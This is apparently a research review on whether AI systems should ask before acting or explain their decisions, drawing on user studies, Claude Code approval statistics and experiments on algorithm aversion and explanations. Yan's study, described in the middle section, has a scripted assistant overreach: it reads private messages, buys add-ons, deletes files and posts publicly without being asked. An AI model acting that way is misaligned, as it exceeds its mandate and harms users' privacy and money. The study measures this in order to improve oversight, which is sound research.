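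Some unforeseen cases come with a warning sign. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed "R" for a navigation point called Rozo. The flight computer instead selected a radio beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around while it was descending among mountains, and it crashed. A turn away from the destination deserves a question, even if nobody foresaw the error that caused it. An assistant could likewise ask whenever an action is unusual for the person or the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% of practitioners checked unexpected requests more carefully.

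Asking about everything may not solve the problem either. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios in which the automation needed their consent. Each scenario contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or in how the automation carried out the instruction. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

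Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that pilots also missed more conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation, so distrusting the automation did not make them better at checking it. Olson attributes the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback about the automation's goals and actions, and partly to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A person who can't foresee a problem may not recognise it in an approval request either, so this objection counts against asking first as well as asking selectively.

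### Approvals given out of fatigue

The objection about fatigue applies mainly to systems that learn, because a record of approvals doesn't show which answers were considered and which were given out of tiredness. Fewer than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (47.7%) thought they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they were "not going to read anything".

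Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Some of these approvals must be sincere, since most of what a coding agent does is routine. But a system that learns from all of them may infer that the user no longer wants to be consulted, and once it stops asking, she has fewer chances to correct it. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, by itself, count as evidence that someone wants the system to decide for her.

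Besides fatigue, another reason to doubt past approvals is that people can misjudge what data a task requires. Wu and colleagues' participants often agreed to share unnecessary data, and did so about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it. A model that predicts such answers correctly will keep sharing too much on their behalf.

A system could give more weight to refusals and to rules the user wrote, since people are less likely to refuse or write a rule without thinking. It could also make mistakes easier to reverse, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or holding an email for ten minutes before sending it. The user would then have less need to predict which files and emails will matter.

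Once a dishonest website has a passport number, no delay of this kind can get it back. For data like that, a fixed rule to always ask, or never to share, is probably safer than relying on predictions, even if they are right 94% of the time.

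## Do people act on the preferences they state?

People who say in a survey that they want an AI system to ask first might mean it and still approve every request. To find out, a researcher has to question people and then watch the same people use a system that asks. Yan (2026) did both in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry.

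### A day with an imaginary assistant

Participants first answered eight questions about what an AI assistant may do, choosing among "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". One question described an assistant that reads the participant's private messages to fill in some details, without being told to.

They then supervised a scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions, in which it tidied an inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, and Yan calls these overreach.

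Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, which had 44 participants, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and left ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. In the third, 35 people set four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

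The people who set rules left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four of their rules. They still received fewer approval requests, an average of 10.9 compared with 18.0 for people who approved every action. But including the time it took to set the rules, they spent about 129 seconds on their decisions, compared with 142 for the other group, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

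The group with rules also stopped less overreach, blocking 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved every action and 53.9% for people with an AI reviewer. Yan puts the gap between the rules and approving every action at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules and the AI reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

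The assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions for the group with rules. Participants had approved 133 of them when it asked, so careless "allow" rules were not the main cause. The table shows how often people in each group said yes.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | AI reviewed first | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
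| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people whose rules already allowed or forbade the request. Ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so the assistant didn't ask them about their messages. Seventeen people approved the request and two had allowed it in advance, so even with everyone counted, the assistant read the messages of 54% of the group, compared with 35% of the people who approved every action.

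It isn't clear why people with rules said yes more often. They may have assumed that their rules already protected them and that any request they still received was probably fine. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since they had fewer requests to answer than the people who approved everything.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its groups are small. Yan registered the main analysis in advance, but only 16 of the 35 people with rules were randomly assigned. Yan recruited the other 19 later to bring the group closer in size to the others. Among the 94 randomly assigned people, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Participants had no real money or messages at risk, which may have made all three groups more relaxed.

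### Asking to be asked, and then saying yes

Most of these people did not act against their stated preferences. In 52 of the 140 cases, the participant had answered "Ask me first" to both questions about a category, and in 51 of those the participant then chose "ask" as the rule. Someone who wants her assistant to ask about travel insurance, and then agrees to pay $12 for it, is acting consistently with her preference.

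Yan uses "overreach" to mean only that the action wasn't part of the task. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, presumably because they thought the call would be useful.

The "never" answers conflict more clearly with what people did. The assistant asked 56 times for approval to do something unrequested after the participant had answered "Never" to the matching question. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Some may have reconsidered, because a $12 policy can seem more reasonable than the unspecified "optional add-on or pass" in the question. Others may have approved without much thought, and Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

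Participants may have set some "ask" rules because one rule had to cover quite different actions. A traveller might be happy for her assistant to pay a necessary fee but never want it to buy extras. She could set only one rule for spending money. Participants' two answers about a category differed in 66 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. So nearly half of the 114 "ask" rules may have been compromises between two firmer preferences.

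That doesn't explain the rules about private information. Both questions in that category described access the user hadn't requested, and so did both actions during the day. A "never" rule would have blocked those two actions and nothing else, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That was sensible, because they didn't know which actions would come up. But it meant that their protection depended on how they answered when the assistant asked, and most of them said yes.

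### What users of a coding agent do

Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes with an assistant that couldn't actually delete anything. Users of Anthropic's product Claude Code let it run commands on their own computers, often for hours. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

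Many users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "allow" for only ten of their 140 rules.

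Anthropic sees the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. But the company published it to explain why automatic review would become the default for many subscribers on 14 August, so it had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective. The figure describes how people behaved before that change, and outsiders can't check it. The 93% figure that Salerno and colleagues cite appears in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The difference could be due to improvements in the agent or to the figures covering different requests, rather than to people becoming less careful.

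These users are also unlike most people who might want an AI agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions. Computing and mathematical jobs were the largest group among the roughly 70% of sessions in which the company could infer the user's occupation. A programmer often understands the command that the agent wants to run and can restore an earlier version of a file if it goes wrong, whereas a traveller with a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can't undo the mistake.

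Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does between receiving a message and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

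Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with newcomers checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, with a heading stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

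Interruptions would probably rise anyway once people turned off approval requests. Someone who reviews each action can stop the agent by refusing approval, but someone who approves actions automatically has to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. But the interruptions do show that many people who give up their say before each action still step in to change the result.

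### What an approval rate can prove

A user who approves 97% of requests may be reviewing them perfectly or not reading them at all. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them are bad, meaning that the user would refuse them if she understood what they would do. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random also approves 970, but on average she refuses only about one of the bad requests.

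| | Perfect reviewer | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved | 970 | 941 |
| Good requests refused | 0 | 29 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 29 |
| Bad requests refused | 30 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

We can learn more from the rate if we know how many requests were bad. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, someone who refused only 30 must have approved at least 70 bad ones. If only five were bad, she must have refused at least 25 good ones and might be too cautious. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them.

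To test directly whether people pay attention to what they approve, a researcher has to include requests known to be bad. Anthropic did this in an experiment by planting dangerous commands, and testers approved most of them. Yan's study comes close, because Yan decided beforehand which actions went beyond the task. But participants might have wanted some of those actions, so their approvals were not necessarily mistakes.

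Rejecting 39% of plans doesn't prove that users paid attention either, since they could have rejected plans at random. But that is much less plausible, because a user who rejects a plan usually has to say what she wants instead or wait for another one.

The gap between plans and single actions also fits how these users divide decisions with the agent. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan covers what to do, which people tend to decide themselves, while many permission requests are more about how to do it.

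### How often people open explanations

Explanations allow a similar comparison, because people can usually ignore them. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017) sent a survey to 541 users of Blendle, a Dutch service that recommends newspaper articles, and received 120 replies. Asked whether more information about why Blendle had chosen an article would be useful, 65 people said yes, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and five didn't know.

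The researchers also added explanations to the real service, such as "Because you seem to like longer articles". Users could see one by moving the cursor over a small "i" icon. Over 24 days, only 9.8% of users with this feature saw an explanation. The feature made no significant difference to how many articles people opened.

About three-quarters of survey respondents were therefore at least somewhat interested in explanations, while 9.8% of users looked at one. The methods probably explain part of this gap. Fewer than a quarter of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in how the service worked. The survey also showed the reasons in full, while the live version put them behind an icon that many readers may never have noticed. However, the 9.8% could include people whose cursor passed over the icon by accident.

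*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) reports a second test on the same service, which lasted 14 days. Half of the users saw plausible reasons for an article's place in the ranking that need not have been the real ones. The other half saw reasons based on what had actually determined its place. In both groups, users viewed only about 3.5 explanations for every 100 articles they read. The more truthful reasons made no significant difference to what people read or how often they looked at explanations, perhaps because readers had no way to tell which kind they were getting.

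People look at explanations far more often in some other settings. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a study of tutoring software, 24 participants opened an explanation for three-quarters of the hints they received, on average. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but the time ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Most of Tran and colleagues' participants also opened the explanation they were offered.

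These rates aren't directly comparable, because Blendle's 9.8% is a share of users over several weeks and the tutoring figure is a share of hints. Still, the difference is easy to understand. A learner who gets a hint is trying to work something out, and an explanation may help. A news reader can read an article's first paragraph to see whether it interests her. Study participants may also feel they ought to look at what the researchers have built.

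### Why people's answers and actions differ

Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience, which may mean that people want to be asked at first and change their minds once they trust the system. But about a fifth of newcomers' sessions already ran without manual approval. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, someone who had never wanted the requests would have seemed to change her mind when she turned them off. The comparison may also reflect who kept using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions presumably like it more than those who gave up after ten. Even at that level, more than half of sessions may have included some manual approval, so experience doesn't remove everyone's wish to be asked.

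Fatigue probably explains some of how people behave with coding agents, given what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. It explains less of Yan's results, because the group that received fewer requests approved more overreach. If people were tired of being consulted in general, they would also approve plans without much scrutiny, but Claude Code's users reject about two in five plans.

The better explanation for that difference is that people respond to questions about things they have views on. Apart from its permission requests, Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to consult the user. In an analysis that Anthropic published in February, 35% of these stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A user can have an opinion about which approach to take, but she has little to decide when asked for the twentieth time to approve a routine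 test. This supports the case for asking selectively, though developers may care about plans for reasons that wouldn't apply to someone booking a train.

Surveys may also have measured what people consider ideal rather than what they do. Earlier research suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. But in a 2026 study described by Anthropic, researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated such tasks in over half of the Claude conversations studied. People were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

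People can delegate a task and still control it. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. An AI model classified the conversations, so the shares depend on what it counted as consequential or delegated. But people who said in a survey that they would keep their legal problems to themselves may well have been describing how they thought they should behave.

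People are also less involved in the details of complex tasks. In software that other companies build with its models, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, and approving each one quickly becomes impractical. A person who cares a great deal about the result may sensibly spend her time on the plan and the finished work instead. The lower figure may therefore be consistent with the selective view, even though that view might lead us to expect more involvement in complex tasks if they matter more.

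These results don't show that people are insincere when they ask to be consulted. In Yan's study, people chose consultation again a few minutes later, when their choice determined how the assistant would behave. Their answers predicted well whether they would choose to be asked, but much less well whether they would refuse anything. If a hospital began asking permission every time it used AI, as many of Verasight's respondents wanted, most patients might say yes every time. They could still be glad to be asked, but their approval would be poor evidence that they had checked anything.

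## Do consultation and explanation give people control and justified trust?

People who defend consultation and explanation usually want people's answers to affect decisions, and want explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. But a patient who says yes every time her hospital asks about AI may feel in charge of her treatment without having changed it. Reading the reasons for a diagnosis may also make her trust the system more, even though it is no more reliable.

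### Felt control and actual control

Suppose the traveller's assistant has a slider from "cheapest" to "most comfortable". She moves it towards comfort and still gets the 7:20, which involves a change of trains. Perhaps the slider isn't connected to anything, or perhaps the 7:20 was the best train on either setting. She could find out by trying both ends of the slider on a few dozen journeys. If the tickets never differ, the slider gives her no actual control, even if she finds it satisfying to move.

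She can also have influence without feeling it. An assistant might learn from her past bookings that she hates changing trains, and then buy her a ticket for the direct 8:05 without asking. Her past choices led to that ticket, but she might well say she had no part in it.

Wu and colleagues planned a news site with settings that don't change the headlines, such as a disconnected slider. The researchers also ask people about their politics beforehand, to give the impression that the site has chosen news to suit them. A company could do the same, which would be cheaper than building working controls.

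### Changing a forecast by two points

The best-known experiments on control gave people a small amount of real control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, but the researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

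In the first study, which had 288 participants, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely.

The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
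|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, not a greater amount of it. People could also prefer an adjustable model because it lets them correct mistakes they spot and keep the forecasts they like. If that were participants' main reason, a limit of 10 percentiles should have attracted many more of them than a limit of two, which is very little when the typical error is 17.5, but it didn't. The study didn't test limits below two percentiles, so it is unclear how little control would have been enough.

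These participants were not deceived about their control, since their changes counted towards their pay. But their willingness to use the model barely indicates how much control they had. A designer who only wants people to accept an algorithm could let them adjust its output by no more than two percentiles.

In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied than people who had to use it unchanged, but those who could adjust it freely were no more satisfied than those limited to 10 percentiles. Having had some control also seems to have made people more willing to give it up. For the second round, 30% of those who had adjusted the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been allowed to adjust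 it. However, as the researchers point out, people who hadn't been allowed to adjust the model got no feedback on how well their own forecasts would have done, which may have left them with a high opinion of their own judgement.

People want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

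### Control compared with explanation

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* repeated the basic experiment with forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals and added an explanation. About half of its 280 participants saw graphs of how the model used the temperature, the time of day and four other factors. Among those who had to choose between the model and their own forecasts, 73.9% chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bikes, and 51.1% if they couldn't. The graphs made much less difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, and the gap was not statistically significant.

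The study favours control over explanation as a way of persuading people to use the model, but by less than the two pairs of percentages suggest. The published counts imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the graphs that runs from about 11 points down to 18 points up, so explanation could still have a useful effect. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and the graphs described how the model worked in general, not why it made a particular forecast.

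In both experiments, people could change the result, but nobody asked them what they wanted. Cheng and Chouldechova studied control over how the model is made. People who could choose the training algorithm were more willing to use the model, but choosing the input factors had no such effect. Giving people control over both how the model was made and its output worked no better than giving them either one alone.

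This pattern is odd if people wanted influence they could use, because most people can form a view on which facts should go into a prediction, but few have a view on training algorithms. Perhaps the choice of algorithm felt more important. The finding needs confirming, since Cheng and Chouldechova also reran an earlier experiment on adjusting forecasts and could only partly reproduce its results.

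*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory study in which an algorithm divided goods among people. The researchers varied what participants learned about the division and whether they could change it. Letting people change the division made it seem fairer throughout. Explaining the outcome sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair, and making the algorithm's standards clear did not by itself make it seem fairer.

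Lee and colleagues give several reasons. People could move goods around to suit circumstances the algorithm didn't know about, which gave them actual control and probably produced better divisions. They also learned that any division has limits. Someone who tries to improve on the algorithm's division and finds that every change upsets somebody may go back to the original and think better of it. Her higher opinion is then based on something she has learned, even though the division hasn't changed.

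### Paying to decide, and being heard too late

People may also value having a say for reasons other than getting a better result. In a 2014 paper on what they call the control premium, Owens, Grossman and Fackler let people bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. People bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of who would be right could justify, giving up expected winnings to keep control of the outcome.

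This is better evidence than a survey answer, because participants gave something up to keep control. It also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they overrated their own answers. But people take pride in what they know when they answer a quiz, and few take similar pride in choosing trains. The premium on control must also have a limit, since in Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen's experiments the return on an investment mattered far more than the right to approve it.

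In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some students give their views before the experimenter set them a work goal, let others speak only after the goal was fixed, and gave the rest no chance to speak. Students who spoke before the goal was set thought the procedure was fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

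The students therefore seem to have valued both influence and the chance to speak. This supports the ask-first view and is hard to explain on the results-first view, since comments made after the goal was set can't have improved it. The finding may not carry over to software, because the students were speaking to a person who was listening. A traveller who types her complaint into a box on the railway's website may not feel heard.

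### Reasons with nothing in them

If being heard can matter without changing the result, a reason might matter even when it contains no information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested this at a photocopier in 1978. People in the queue were more likely to let someone go first if she gave a reason. For a small favour, saying that she needed to make copies, which told them nothing new, worked about as well as saying that she was in a rush. For a larger favour, the uninformative reason no longer worked.

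Psychologists call such reasons placebic, after the placebo. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested them in a prototype food recommender and found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones. It was a small laboratory study, and choosing a meal may be closer to the small favour than to the large one. Still, if explanations raise trust in a study where no group gets empty ones, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or only to the presence of some text.

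The amount of explanation also affects trust. Kizilcec (2016) varied how much students in an online course were told about how an algorithm had adjusted the grades they gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received some explanation of it. With still more detail, their trust was lower again. The explanation made no difference to students who got roughly the grade they expected. This fits the idea that people want explanations when something surprises them, but it doesn't show whether the disappointed students should have trusted their grades.

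### Suggestions for a nursing rota

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations can please people without changing what they do. The researchers built a trial system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's rota, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. They tested it with 16 people, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers and four of them nurses. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that came with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without one.

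| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of looking time on the suggestions and reasons | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the rota | 71.2% | 63.5% |

The first two rows are averages and the others are medians from eye-tracking glasses. Acceptance and confidence did not change significantly, but attention did. Most participants who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But trust scores from the questionnaires did not differ significantly between the two versions.

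Rollwagen and colleagues think that the explanations replaced checking. People looked less at the rota, where a bad suggestion would show, and the researchers think they were reassured just by being given a reason. They compare this to the effect of placebic explanations. That may be right, but extra text takes time to read, so the share of time spent on the rota would probably have fallen anyway. A good explanation should also reduce the need for checking. The researchers can't tell whether participants checked too little, because they counted how many suggestions were accepted but didn't score whether each one deserved to be.

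Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a modest effect on acceptance, and three of them never noticed the explanations.

### Why a correlation of 0.71 doesn't settle the matter

In the same study, people's trust in the system correlated strongly with how explainable they thought it was (0.71, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation). This correlation alone does not show that explanations build trust.

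Suppose one ward manager rates the system 6 out of 7 for both trust and explainability, with or without explanations. Another rates it 3 for both, again with or without explanations. The trust and explainability ratings are perfectly correlated, even though the explanations had no effect on either manager. The correlation arises only because one manager likes the system more than the other.

Several things could produce such a difference. Some people give high marks to everything. People who already trust a system may also read its explanations more charitably, so that trust raises the rating of the explanation rather than the reverse. Or a system's ease of use may lead people both to trust it and to find it easy to understand. Rollwagen and colleagues' figures give some support to this last possibility, because trust and explainability each had a correlation of 0.67 with how practical people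 found the system. Removing the influence of practicality with the standard formula, (0.71 − 0.67²)/(1 − 0.67²), lowers the correlation between trust and explainability from 0.71 to about 0.47. So a good part of the original correlation might reflect practicality, and the rest needn't be the effect of explaining.

The figure probably also pools each person's ratings of all five versions of the system, because the researchers report correlations as low as 0.27 as significant, which is possible with 80 observations but not with 16. If the ratings are pooled, a person who habitually gives high marks counts five times.

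To test whether explanations cause trust, Rollwagen and colleagues also compared versions with and without explanations, presented in random order and otherwise identical. Trust didn't reliably change. The comparison was small, but it is better evidence about cause than the correlation.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people judge loan applications with AI advice and reports that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with one that people could question. But the study is too small to rely on. It had only 15 participants for four kinds of explanation, so each average comes from about four people, and one unusually trusting participant could change it a good deal.

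Sunny also used two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. People were more accepting of the less accurate one if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, which Sunny takes as a sign that people value a transparent process. If the result is real, it could equally be a warning, because explanations made people more comfortable with a system that was wrong about a third of the time.

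### A reason for this instead of that

Explanations might work better if they answered the question people have in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested this with software that chooses actions according to its stored goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, a system fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the system prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the explanation needs only two parts, that it had a card and that it prefers to use its own. This shorter explanation is contrastive, meaning that it covers only what separates the action from a particular alternative.

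Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. For each of six situations, one group read a full explanation, one read a contrastive explanation and one read none. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. With contrastive explanations, the median trust ratings out of 5 were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, they were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which of these two belongs to which system.

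But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated.

People's preferences didn't follow the same pattern. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one gave the reason the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what readers wanted to know. Winikoff suggests letting people state the alternative themselves.

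He treats lower trust as a bad outcome because the systems in his scenarios were trustworthy. If the robot had been about to burn the pancake, an explanation that lowered people's trust would have been a success. None of the three groups faced that situation, so the study can't show which kind of explanation helps people notice a mistake.

### How to test whether trust is justified

Trust is justified when it depends on how good the advice is. A test therefore needs some advice that is right and some that is wrong, and a separate count of how often people follow each. Suppose an assistant recommends 100 tickets to the traveller, of which 80 are right for her and 20 are wrong. (These figures are invented.)

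| Explanation | Right tickets she accepts | Wrong tickets she accepts | All tickets she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Reassuring | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| Informative | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |

The reassuring explanation made her accept everything more often, good or bad, though a researcher who looked only at the last column would think it worked best. With the informative explanation, she turned down most of the wrong tickets, so she relied on the assistant less when it was wrong.

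The reassuring explanation leads her to accept 16 more right tickets but also four more wrong ones, and she might be happy with that. But the gain depends on the assistant being right most of the time. If a software update left it with 20 right tickets and 80 wrong ones, the same explanation would lead her to accept 72 of the wrong ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often members of the US public and people at the military academy at West Point rejected correct advice, and how often they accepted wrong advice, when identifying aircraft. The rate of rejecting correct advice was 45.1% among the public and 44.4% at West Point, and both groups made this mistake significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. When people mostly err this way, an explanation that increases their trust could help. Whether more trust is good therefore depends on which mistake people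 were making before, which a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure.

Telling people when a system is unsure could help them rely on it less when it is likely to be wrong. Rollwagen and colleagues tried this in another part of their study, with forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. A shaded band around each forecast showed the range of likely values, and a wider band meant more uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain days, many participants misread the band and picked the days when it was highest instead of widest, even with a note that explained how to read it.

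The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence is appropriate on days when the forecast is uncertain, but they often couldn't tell which days those were. When they could also see how the previous month's forecasts had turned out, they identified 75% of the most uncertain days for staff absences on average, up from 44%. They always saw that version last, though, so practice may explain the improvement, and there was no similar gain for the forecasts of care.

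### Feeling respected

Someone who values consultation and explanation as forms of respect may find this test too narrow. A rejected applicant who gets an honest reason still doesn't get the job, and may not trust the employer any more, but the employer has treated her as someone who is owed a reason. The students who spoke after their goal was fixed received a similar kind of respect. If people feel better treated, they benefit, whether or not their decisions improve.

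This is a good reply, but it doesn't excuse pretending to give people influence. The students could see that the goal had already been set, so nobody was misleading them. A traveller who moves a slider that does nothing may feel just as good, but that's because the railway has deceived her. If she found out, she would probably feel less respected than if there had been no slider. The railway could instead tell her that it can't change its decision about her refund but would like to know what went wrong, provided someone will read her answer.

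Respect for the person consulted also does not help other people who depend on the decision. A ward manager may feel more respected when software explains its suggestions, but if the explanations lead her to check the rota less carefully, her patients could end up with too few nurses.

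## When consultation helps a decision and when it slows it

An approval request takes a few seconds of the traveller's time whether or not it improves her journey. If she stops a bad purchase, the request was worth her time. If she approves a good one, she gains nothing, and if she refuses a good one, she is worse off than if the assistant had never asked. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often each of these happens and how much she could gain or lose.

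### A calendar assistant that could act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, a Microsoft program that made appointments from emails, decided whether to consult the user. When the user opened a message, LookOut used software trained on about 1,000 earlier messages to estimate how likely she was to want an appointment. It could then fill in the appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

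Horvitz's method gives each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1 and picks the option with the highest expected value. The values in this table are invented.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If there is an even chance that she wants an appointment, asking has an expected value of 0.80, doing nothing 0.65 and filling in the appointment 0.60, so LookOut should ask. If g is the probability that she wants an appointment, asking and filling it in are equally good when 0.9g + 0.7(1 − g) = 1.0g + 0.2(1 − g), which gives g = 0.83. Asking and doing nothing are equally good when g = 0.29. With these values, LookOut should do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 83%, and fill in the appointment without asking above 83%.

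The threshold for acting depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. For example, if the value of an unwanted appointment falls from 0.2 to 0, the threshold rises from 83% to 88%. When the user is in a hurry, a failure to help does more harm, so the system should act even when it is less sure.

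LookOut also limited the disruption a bad guess could cause. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew after a while. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened her calendar at the likely week and left the rest to her, so it could sometimes do part of the job instead of asking. Horvitz presents a set of design principles with LookOut as the one example, and he doesn't report whether it saved its users any time.

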